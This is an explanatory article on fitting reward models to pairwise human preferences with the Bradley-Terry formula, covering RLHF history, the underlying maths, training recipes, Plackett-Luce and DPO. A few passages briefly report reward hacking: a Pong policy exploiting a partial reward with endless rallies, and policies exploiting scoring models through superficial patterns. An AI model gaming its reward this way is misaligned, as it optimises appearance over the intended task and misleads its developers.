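# Learning reward models from pairwise human preferences with the Bradley-Terry objective

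## What is a reward model, and why train it on comparisons?

A reward model is a trained model that assigns a single number, or score, to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path across a room. Developers want outputs that people would prefer to get higher scores. The scores then stand in for human judgment while developers train the system, which may produce far more outputs than people could review. Developers commonly fit reward models to pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

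Reward models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step, the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that grades the result. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Training changes the policy so that its trajectories collect more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of training it heats the room when it is cold.

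Someone can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but few goals are that easy to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behavior that scores well but that people don't want. A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but not easily if the machine has many joints and a body unlike a human one. The same person can still watch the machine and recognize whether it did well.

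### From a pair of outputs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's ability to recognize a good result. It replaces a handwritten reward with one fitted to people's choices, in three steps.

The training data comes from people comparing outputs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator prefers the polite reply, and the prompt, the two replies and the label together make up a preference pair. The comparisons are similar for robots. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),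 people watched two clips of paths with the same start, goal and obstacles, and recorded which they preferred. If the scenes differed, an annotator might favor a path simply because it went through an emptier room.

Next, developers fit the reward model by adjusting a neural network until it tends to give the preferred output of each pair the higher score. The network can then score a single email or path, including one that no annotator has seen.

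In the last step, the developers train the policy to raise those scores. The chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Developers train a robot's policy the same way, with paths in place of replies.

This vocabulary fits robots better than chatbots. For a chatbot, the prompt serves as the state and the entire reply counts as one action, which gets one score. A robot's path is a sequence of actions, so training has to spread a judgment about the whole clip over its individual moments. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that comparisons of clips do not uniquely determine how much reward each moment deserves. Authors also count the steps differently. Lambert treats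 collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as one step, and counts an earlier round of training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions, as the first step.

### Comparing and rating

Developers could instead ask annotators to rate each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). But annotators interpret the scale differently, so one may give a 3 to a reply that another gives a 4. Even one annotator's standards can shift, and someone who has just read fifty bad replies may rate a mediocre one more generously. A reward model fitted to these ratings would treat such inconsistencies as differences between outputs. Comparisons remove much of this problem, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree that the polite email is better.

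Christiano and colleagues reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots. To rule out human inconsistency, they also took labels from a program that knew the true reward, fitting some reward models to its exact totals and others to its comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons thus comes partly from how people judge and partly from how the rewards vary, and the second part depends on the task.

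People also often find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct example for a model to imitate.

The drawback is that a comparison does not record how much better the winner is. If one path brushes a chair and another strikes a person, and both lose to the same collision-free path, the two comparisons get the same label.

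Some annotation forms record the strength of a preference, either on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale without ties. According to Lambert, developers most often reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Meta instead used them in training Llama 2's reward model, adding a term to the loss that required a larger gap between scores when annotators had rated the preference as stronger. It dropped the term for Llama 3, after the benefit shrank with scale.

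A single comparison doesn't record how much better one output is than the other, but a large collection of comparisons recovers some of this information. People choose a clearly better output more reliably than a slightly better one, so the frequency of a choice indicates how strong the preference is. The Bradley-Terry model depends on this. However, the level of agreement is a poor guide to how much a difference matters. A hundred annotators might all prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to one with it, but split evenly between a sound reply and one that contains a subtle and dangerous error.

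A label also doesn't show whether either output was good. Lambert notes that the winner need only be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. The label omits the annotator's reasons too, so *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* had people tag each choice with a reason and trained the network to predict the tags as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and from within a particular culture, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that some will reward a confident answer that is false.

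### From psychology to chatbots

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed placing things on a scale by asking people to judge them two at a time. The distance between two items depended on how often people placed one above the other. Thurstone began with objects such as weights and samples of handwriting, and soon moved on to opinions, which have no physical measurement. In one study, people judged which of two statements about capital punishment expressed the stronger attitude. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model also builds a scale from paired comparisons, but uses a different curve to convert these frequencies into distances. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related to it. Economists developed similar models to study choices such as which means of transport city residents use.

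Reinforcement learning researchers used ratings before they used comparisons. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions directly, and a reward model learned from the scores. Other researchers tried comparisons before 2017, but on small problems or with hand-designed features.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied learning from comparisons to deep neural networks. While the policy acted in its environment, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and the researchers continually refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Annotators could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers trained several reward models and showed annotators the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most, a shortcut that made results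 worse on some tasks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the system. Most of the annotators were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels were usually a little less useful than labels from a program that knew the true reward, and at worst half as efficient. Human labels were clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favor clips in which the robot stood upright.

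The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, the system improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car, while the game's own score gave the algorithm little feedback. These comparisons are rough because each result with human labels comes from a single run.

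In the paper's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence and land upright each time, although nobody had written a reward function for a good backflip. It learned this in under an hour from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

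In one experiment, people labeled clips only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy optimized for that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019, and others soon used it for summarizing text and answering questions. Later systems followed the procedure used for InstructGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers first trained a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fitted a reward model with 33,000 prompts and optimized the policy on 31,000. Annotators ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected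 the data.

### Pairwise reward models in late 2026

Since then, two other sources of reward have replaced Bradley-Terry models for many tasks. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can grade it, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. For other tasks, many laboratories use a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out a judgment before it gives a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. According to *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reward models that directly score a finished answer are efficient and give steady scores, but a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns; generative judges resist this better but give noisier scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*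 (2025) cites several studies in which generative judges also generalized better than Bradley-Terry models. Lambert still ranks generative judges behind other reward models on standard tests. That seems to conflict with a result in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where a language-model judge, combined with a written checklist and programmatic checks, outscored the trained reward models it was compared with on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better reply.

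Developers therefore rely less on pairwise scores to train the largest language models, though they still use the pairs themselves. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gave up such scores entirely. Programs grade the checkable tasks, and the model being trained judges the rest against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA still uses RLHF to improve conversation. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after training on checkable tasks. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it uses newly collected preference data and a generative judge that compares every reply to a fixed one from another model. Human comparisons now help to train judges of this kind. The Bradley-Terry form is still dominant among reward models as a class, however, according to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and developers keep choosing it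 when they want a quick score for something no program can check. *IdeaReward* (2026) applies it to research ideas, using 19,670 pairs assembled automatically from sources such as peer reviews, citation data and language-model judgments. The robot-path study with the tagged reasons also uses it.

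## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about a choice between two options?

The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a positive number, its strength. The chance that option A beats option B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the polite email to the professor has strength 4 and the rude one has strength 1, annotators should choose the polite one four times in five. Strengths of 400 and 100 would give the same probability, since only the ratio matters. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently more than twenty years later.

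A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so reward models work with the logarithm of the strength. Write p_A = exp(r_A), where exp is the exponential function and r_A is A's score. Put this into the formula, divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and the result is:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score gap, r_A − r_B, which follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The odds, meaning A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds.

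In chess, the analyst estimates a separate strength for each player from that player's games. A reward model uses the same formula for the choice, but computes every score with one shared function of the prompt and the reply. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shared function lets the model predict preferences between replies that no annotator has seen.

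### Hidden scores and noisy impressions

The logistic curve also follows from a simple account of how people choose, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose an annotator's impression of each option equals its score plus some random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the larger impression. The shape of the curve depends on the distribution of the noise, and Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Its probability density is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side.

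Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that treats the choice as a race between two random events. Gumbel noise has the same distribution as −log Y, where Y is the random waiting time for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. A's impression is therefore r_A − log Y_A = log(p_A / Y_A), which exceeds B's exactly when Y_A / p_A is smaller than Y_B / p_B. The quantity Y_A / p_A is the waiting time for an event with rate p_A, so A wins if its event happens before an independent event with rate p_B. The probability density for A's event happening at time t, before B's, is p_A exp(−p_A t) × exp(−p_B t). Integrating over all times t gives p_A / (p_A + p_B).

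Thurstone's model assumes normal noise. The difference between two normal noise terms is also normal, so the model uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The two models' predictions are nearly identical over most of the range, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models usually look very similar too. They also describe a 1967 rationale for choosing between the models, based on how an impression forms from many small stimuli: its noise is close to normal if the impression is their average, and often close to Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. This may be a reasonable account of how people judge the loudness of a tone, but it seems hard to test when a person is comparing two emails.

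Preference pairs cannot show whether annotators' impressions contain Gumbel noise, even when a reward model predicts the pairs well. Yellott proved that other noise distributions give exactly the same probabilities as Gumbel noise when people choose between two options, and that only choices among three or more can distinguish them. Thurstone was tentative about his own choice of distribution and suggested trying others, including triangular ones.

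### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without mentioning noise. His choice axiom holds that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a person offered coffee, tea and milk chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. If the milk runs out, the axiom requires coffee and tea to keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so the person should now choose coffee 62.5% of the time.

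The formula follows from the axiom if each option's strength is defined as its probability of being chosen when every option is available. The probability of choosing an option from a smaller set is then its strength divided by the total strength of the set. For two options A and B, with strengths p_A and p_B, the probability of choosing A is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The axiom can give implausible predictions when two of the options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter splits trips evenly between a car and a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The axiom requires the car and the red bus to keep their 1-to-1 ratio, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third of the trips. A more plausible result is that the car keeps its half and the buses split the rest.

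Copying every option equally causes no such trouble. Yellott imagines replacing one coffee, one tea and one milk with the same number of identical cups of each. It seems fair to expect the chance of choosing coffee to stay the same. Among models with independent noise of the same kind for every option, only the model with Gumbel noise guarantees this. Yellott's condition is weaker than Luce's axiom, but implies the axiom when combined with Thurstone's account of noisy impressions.

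### What the formula rules out

These derivations, and the more than twenty others that Hamilton and colleagues collect, show that the formula is a natural one to write down. One of those others shows that it needs the fewest arithmetic operations of any formula with a few sensible properties. But none of the derivations is evidence of how annotators behave. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model and says that real preferences often violate them. The model also assumes that there are no ties and that other options don't influence the choice.

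The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single score. If one reply is more accurate but less friendly than another, its score has to combine both qualities, weighted the same way for every annotator. If half the annotators always prefer the blunt reply and half always prefer the gentle one, the model gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

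The model assumes that the probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If two jokes have scores 1 apart, the higher-scoring joke should be chosen 73% of the time. The same should hold for two long technical proofs with scores 1 apart, even if annotators make far more mistakes on the proofs. The model also assumes that the order on the screen doesn't matter, which excludes annotators who favor whichever reply comes first. The plain model has no term for such effects, but statisticians add one for home advantage in sport, and Fang and colleagues describe general versions of this approach.

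Together, these two assumptions exclude cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern. The model also requires more than a consistent order. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity. These restrictions apply to probabilities, so individual labels can still form cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, three labels, one for each pair, will form a cycle about 11% of the time. A few cycles in a dataset therefore don't show that the model is wrong.

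The model assumes that labels are independent, so the noise in one label is unrelated to the noise in another. An annotator who consistently prefers long replies breaks this assumption, because that preference biases many labels in the same direction. Rankings also break it. When an annotator ranks nine replies, developers can extract 36 pairs, but all 36 come from one sitting and one person's reading of the prompt. Treating them as 36 separate judgments overstates how much the developers have learned.

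The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "equally good" or "can't compare", although Christiano and colleagues offered their annotators both of those answers. Extensions from 1967 and 1970 add a probability for ties.

Finally, the model assumes that other options don't influence the choice, which is Luce's axiom again. This matters when the pairs come from longer rankings. Taking a pair from a ranking of nine replies assumes that the other seven did not affect the order of those two. But a reply that looks concise beside eight rambling ones might look worse beside a single decent one.

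Ten replies to a prompt form 45 pairs, and without a model each pair needs its own probability. The Bradley-Terry model describes all 45 with nine free numbers, so developers can use a few comparisons to predict the rest. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states that this simplification loses nothing exactly when each reply to a prompt can be given a positive number such that the odds in every compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. In some experiments people violate this condition, which raises the separate problem of what a fitted score then means.

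### No zero point and no natural unit

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the predicted probability. Statisticians therefore fix the scores by convention, for example by making them sum to zero or by setting one option's score to zero. According to Fang and colleagues, one such convention determines all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every option to every other. If two chess leagues never play each other, an analyst can raise every rating in one league by 500 points without changing how well the ratings fit the results.

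For a reward model, every prompt is a league of its own, because annotators compare replies only with other replies to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states the consequence as a proposition. Take any function c that assigns a number to each prompt x, and add c(x) to the score of every reply to that prompt. The constant cancels:

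(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt leaves every predicted preference between them unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives a polite email a score of 2 and a poem, written for a different prompt, a score of 3. The labels do not support the conclusion that the poem is better, because a model that scored every reply to the email prompt five points higher would fit the labels equally well and give the email a 7. The network does produce one particular set of scores, since it uses the same weights for every prompt, but no comparison has tested how scores for different prompts relate to each other.

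The same holds for a robot's paths in different scenes. A path through a crowded corridor may score 4 and a path through an empty room 1, even though no annotator judged the corridor path safer. No score, including zero, marks where acceptable behavior begins, which makes it hard to use the score as a safety limit.

The size of the scores is partly a matter of convention too. Return to the noisy impressions, and multiply both the scores and the noise by ten. Every impression is ten times larger, the larger of two impressions is still the larger, and the annotator makes the same choices. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, use this argument to show that choices can never reveal how much noise there is. They reveal only the score gap relative to the noise. Writing s for the scale of the noise makes the trade-off explicit:

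P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / s))

Analysts usually set s to 1, as the earlier formulas do. Scores are then measured relative to the noise, so a score gap of 1.28 equals one standard deviation of the noise in a single impression. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that the scale still exists after being set to 1, and that this matters when applying the model in a particular setting.

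A small gap between two scores can mean that the outputs are close in quality or that the people comparing them were careless. Suppose careful annotators choose a polite email over a rude one 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. Tired annotators with the same taste but twice the noise in their judgments would choose the polite email only 67% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their labels would give a gap of 0.69. With no noise, annotators would choose the polite email every time, and as the noise grew, their choices would approach 50/50.

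Developers can add the same constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the predicted probabilities, but multiplying the scores changes them unless the noise scale s is multiplied by the same factor. For example, doubling the gap of 1.39 while s stays at 1 would raise the predicted probability from 80% to 94%.

### Predicting a comparison that nobody has made

Because the score gaps between options add, the odds of one option beating another multiply. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 80/20 = 4 for A over B and 70/30 = 2.33 for B over C. The odds for A over C are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, so A should beat C about 90% of the time (9.33/10.33). The corresponding score gaps are 1.39 and 0.85, which add up to 2.23 when summed before rounding.

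An informal argument shows why multiplying the odds is reasonable. Suppose we judge A against C only through their results against B. We count a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, count a win for C if both results go the other way, and ignore mixed results. A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and C with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which gives the same odds of 9.33 to 1 as multiplying. This argument was put forward in 1983 as establishing the only correct way to compare teams that had not all played each other, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". It does show that multiplying the odds is more than a by-product of the Bradley-Terry formula. The statistician I. J. Good had already proved in 1955 that the converse also holds, so anyone who assumes that odds multiply must accept the Bradley-Terry model.

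With Thurstone's normal noise, A would beat C 91% of the time, so the choice of noise hardly matters in this example. It matters more when preferences are nearly certain, where both models become fragile.

Suppose annotators have compared two polite emails, A and C, with a rude one, B, but have not compared A with C. A beats B 99% of the time, and B beats C 2% of the time, so the odds are 99 for A over B and 0.0204 for B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C are the product of these, 2.02, so A should beat C about 67% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use these numbers to examine what happens if training gets the 99% slightly wrong.

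| A beats B | Score gap between A and B | Predicted rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | about 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | about 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | about 99.5% |

An error of one percentage point in either direction turns a moderate preference into indifference or near-certainty. (The paper prints 0.96 for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.995.) This happens because the logistic curve is flat near its ends, so a tiny change in the percentage corresponds to a large change in the score gap. When A beats B 99% of the time, a small change in that rate changes the predicted probability that A beats C by about 22 times as much.

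Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth model based on score gaps, not just the logistic one, can become arbitrarily sensitive when preferences approach 0% or 100%. The predictions still depend on the type of noise. For the case in the last row, normal noise gives C about a 5% chance of beating A, while the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.5%. We can't tell from the comparisons with B which prediction is right.

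More labels of the same kind help only slowly. If A's true win rate against B is 99%, a hundred comparisons will include no loss for A about 37% of the time, and if the rate is 99.99%, they will almost never include one. A perfect record is therefore compatible with very different score gaps. No finite gap makes a win certain, so if A never loses, its best-fitting score grows without limit unless the developers penalize large scores. Comparisons with an obviously bad reply are easy to collect and annotators rarely disagree about them, but they provide little information about which of two good replies is better. A few dozen direct comparisons of A with C would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% preference from a 99.5% one.

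## How is a reward model trained on preference pairs?

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

Take the two emails to the professor. The network reads the prompt with the polite email and returns a score of 0.3. It then reads the prompt with the rude email, using the same weights, and returns 1.1. The gap, preferred minus rejected, is −0.8, so the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of only 31%. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

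loss = −log σ(gap) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the loss is 1.17. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Normally it averages the loss over a batch of pairs before each update.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −1 / (1 + exp(gap)). Its size equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so the more wrong the model is about a pair, the more that pair influences the weights.

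| Score gap | Probability given to the label | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradient for the weights is this slope multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two scores. An update therefore raises the polite email's score and lowers the rude one's. A weight change that moves both scores equally does not affect the loss.

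The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the score of an option that never loses a comparison keeps growing. The same happens across a whole dataset if the data is perfectly separable, meaning that some setting of the network ranks every training pair correctly. If the network's last step is a weighted sum, doubling the weights in that sum then doubles every gap and lowers every loss. The gaps grow slowly, though. In the simplest case, where each update moves two scores directly, making ten times as many updates eventually adds only about 2.3 to the gap.

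Disagreement between annotators stops this growth. If 80 of 100 annotators choose the polite email, their labels push the gap up and the other 20 push it down. These balance at a gap of 1.39, where the model predicts an 80% chance that the polite email is chosen. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can memorize those labels. The size of its gaps then depends partly on when the developers stopped training.

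### Turning a language model into a reward model

Developers usually use a language model already trained on large amounts of text as the backbone. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each. A token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's numbers can reflect the entire prompt and reply. The reward head multiplies each of the last token's numbers by a weight and adds the results to get the score. Training usually adjusts both the backbone and the head.

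According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the training pairs instead of general patterns. Rankings make overfitting more likely. When an InstructGPT annotator ranked nine replies, each reply appeared in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. Shuffling those pairs into the dataset would have shown the model the same replies repeatedly within one epoch. InstructGPT's developers instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating the training, and batching the pairs together lets the network compute nine scores instead of 72.

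Some developers also center the scores, because large offsets can cause problems for the algorithm that later trains the policy. They can subtract a constant from every score after training, or add a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint toward zero. The penalty gives typical replies to different prompts about the same score, although no annotator has judged those replies equally good.

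### A complete recipe from 2026

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained reward models to predict which of two websites a user would prefer. The pairs came from Arena, a service where people give the same request to two anonymous AI models, try the results and vote. The researchers removed ties and websites that failed to build. They gave the reward model the user's request and the website's code, and in some versions also a screenshot and a recording of another AI system trying out the site.

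| Part of the recipe | Choice |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights |
| Reward head | One score, read from a special token at the end of the input |
| Weights that training changed | The language backbone and the reward head, but not the part that processes images |
| Data | 20,160 pairs for training and 4,460 for validation |
| Loss | Standard Bradley-Terry |
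| Length of training | One epoch in batches of 32 pairs, or 630 updates |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 throughout, with the Adam optimizer |
| Maximum input | 32,768 tokens per website |
| Choice of final model | The version with the highest validation accuracy, checked every 20 updates |
| Repetitions | Five, with different random seeds |

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is tiny because the backbone already works well. The recipe has no penalty on large weights. A single epoch and the validation checks keep the model from fitting the training pairs too closely.

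Chi and colleagues tested the models on 6,858 newer pairs. The code-only version matched the users' votes 69.7% of the time, and the version that also received recordings matched them 70.8% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 68.2% and 70.2%.) The recordings took up input space, so the model often received less of the code. About 60% of websites reached the maximum input length with recordings, compared with 10% with code alone.

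A separate experiment on pairs of games compared backbones of different sizes. With code and recordings, the models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights both reached about 70.2%, and the one with 27 billion reached 71.4%. Retraining with a different random seed typically changed a result by about half a percentage point, so a single run could easily have hidden or exaggerated these differences.

Removing the broken websites made the pairs cleaner, but the reward model never learned to score failures. When the researchers later used such models to train a website-building policy, they had to set those scores by hand, from −3.5 for a page that didn't display to −5 for submitting nothing.

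### Learning from whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to a ranking of any length. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best reply from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a reply is its strength, exp(score), divided by the total strength of the replies still available.

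Suppose three replies have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance that the first reply ranks first is 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%. The chance that the second then beats the third is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The probability of the complete ranking is the product, 49%. Developers train on the negative logarithm of this product, as they do with pairs. With two replies, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

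This method treats a ranking of nine replies as eight successive choices, rather than as 36 pairs that the model wrongly assumes are independent. But it relies on Luce's choice axiom at every step and assumes that the annotator picks the best reply first and works down. An annotator who first discards the worst replies would produce rankings with a different pattern. Lambert gives the Starling chatbots as an early example of models trained with this kind of loss. The trained reward model still scores single replies.

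### Direct preference optimization

Developers can also fit a policy to preference pairs without training a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, maximizing the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the original chatbot's.

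For any reward r, this goal has a known best solution. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original chatbot writes reply y to prompt x. The best policy multiplies this probability by exp(r(x, y) / β), then divides by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, the loss is:

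loss = −log σ(β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)))

The policy replaces the reward model. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability under the policy to its probability before this training began. Each update makes A more likely relative to B.

With β at 0.1, a common value, a predicted preference of 80% requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow about a millionfold. Small changes per token can produce this growth, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Making each token of a 200-token email about 7% more likely would be enough.

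DPO, like a reward model, has difficulty with perfectly separable data. If annotators always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, however far the policy moves from the original chatbot. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also point out that without a separate reward model it is difficult or impossible to improve results when the model is used, for example by generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

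### Which comparisons teach the most

The gradient is largest for pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label. This helps correct the model's errors, but it also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. If the model correctly scores the polite email 4 points above the rude one, a label that mistakenly prefers the rude one produces a gradient of 0.98, about 55 times the 0.018 produced by a correct label.

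A comparison also gives more information about the score gap when people's choices are more evenly split. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A, so it is highest at p = 50% and about 25 times lower at 99%. This favors comparing replies of similar quality.

But close pairs are also the hardest to order correctly. If people prefer A 80% of the time, the majority of nine labels will favor A in 98% of cases. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the majority will favor A in only about 55% of cases. So close pairs are good for measuring a gap, but learning the order takes far fewer labels when the gap is large.

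Pukdee and colleagues combine the size of the true gaps, which they call the margin, with a quantity called connectivity. A trained model orders two replies correctly if its error in estimating their gap is smaller than the gap itself. Connectivity determines how well the training pairs limit this error. It is low when two score functions can give nearly the same gap for every training pair but very different gaps for the replies that matter later. The labels then cannot be used to tell which function is right. Connectivity is zero in the extreme case, which is like two chess leagues that never play each other.

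Their main result puts a lower limit on accuracy. If the network is able to represent the true scores, then with high probability, for any gap size k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

The number C is smaller with more training pairs and larger with a more flexible network. A larger k shrinks the second term, but fewer test pairs have a gap that large.

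The researchers tested this with 16 artificial items whose true scores came from a small neural network. In one experiment, they kept the items in the same order but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. This substantially improved accuracy when there were few training pairs, especially on the closest pairs, but the advantage shrank as they added data.

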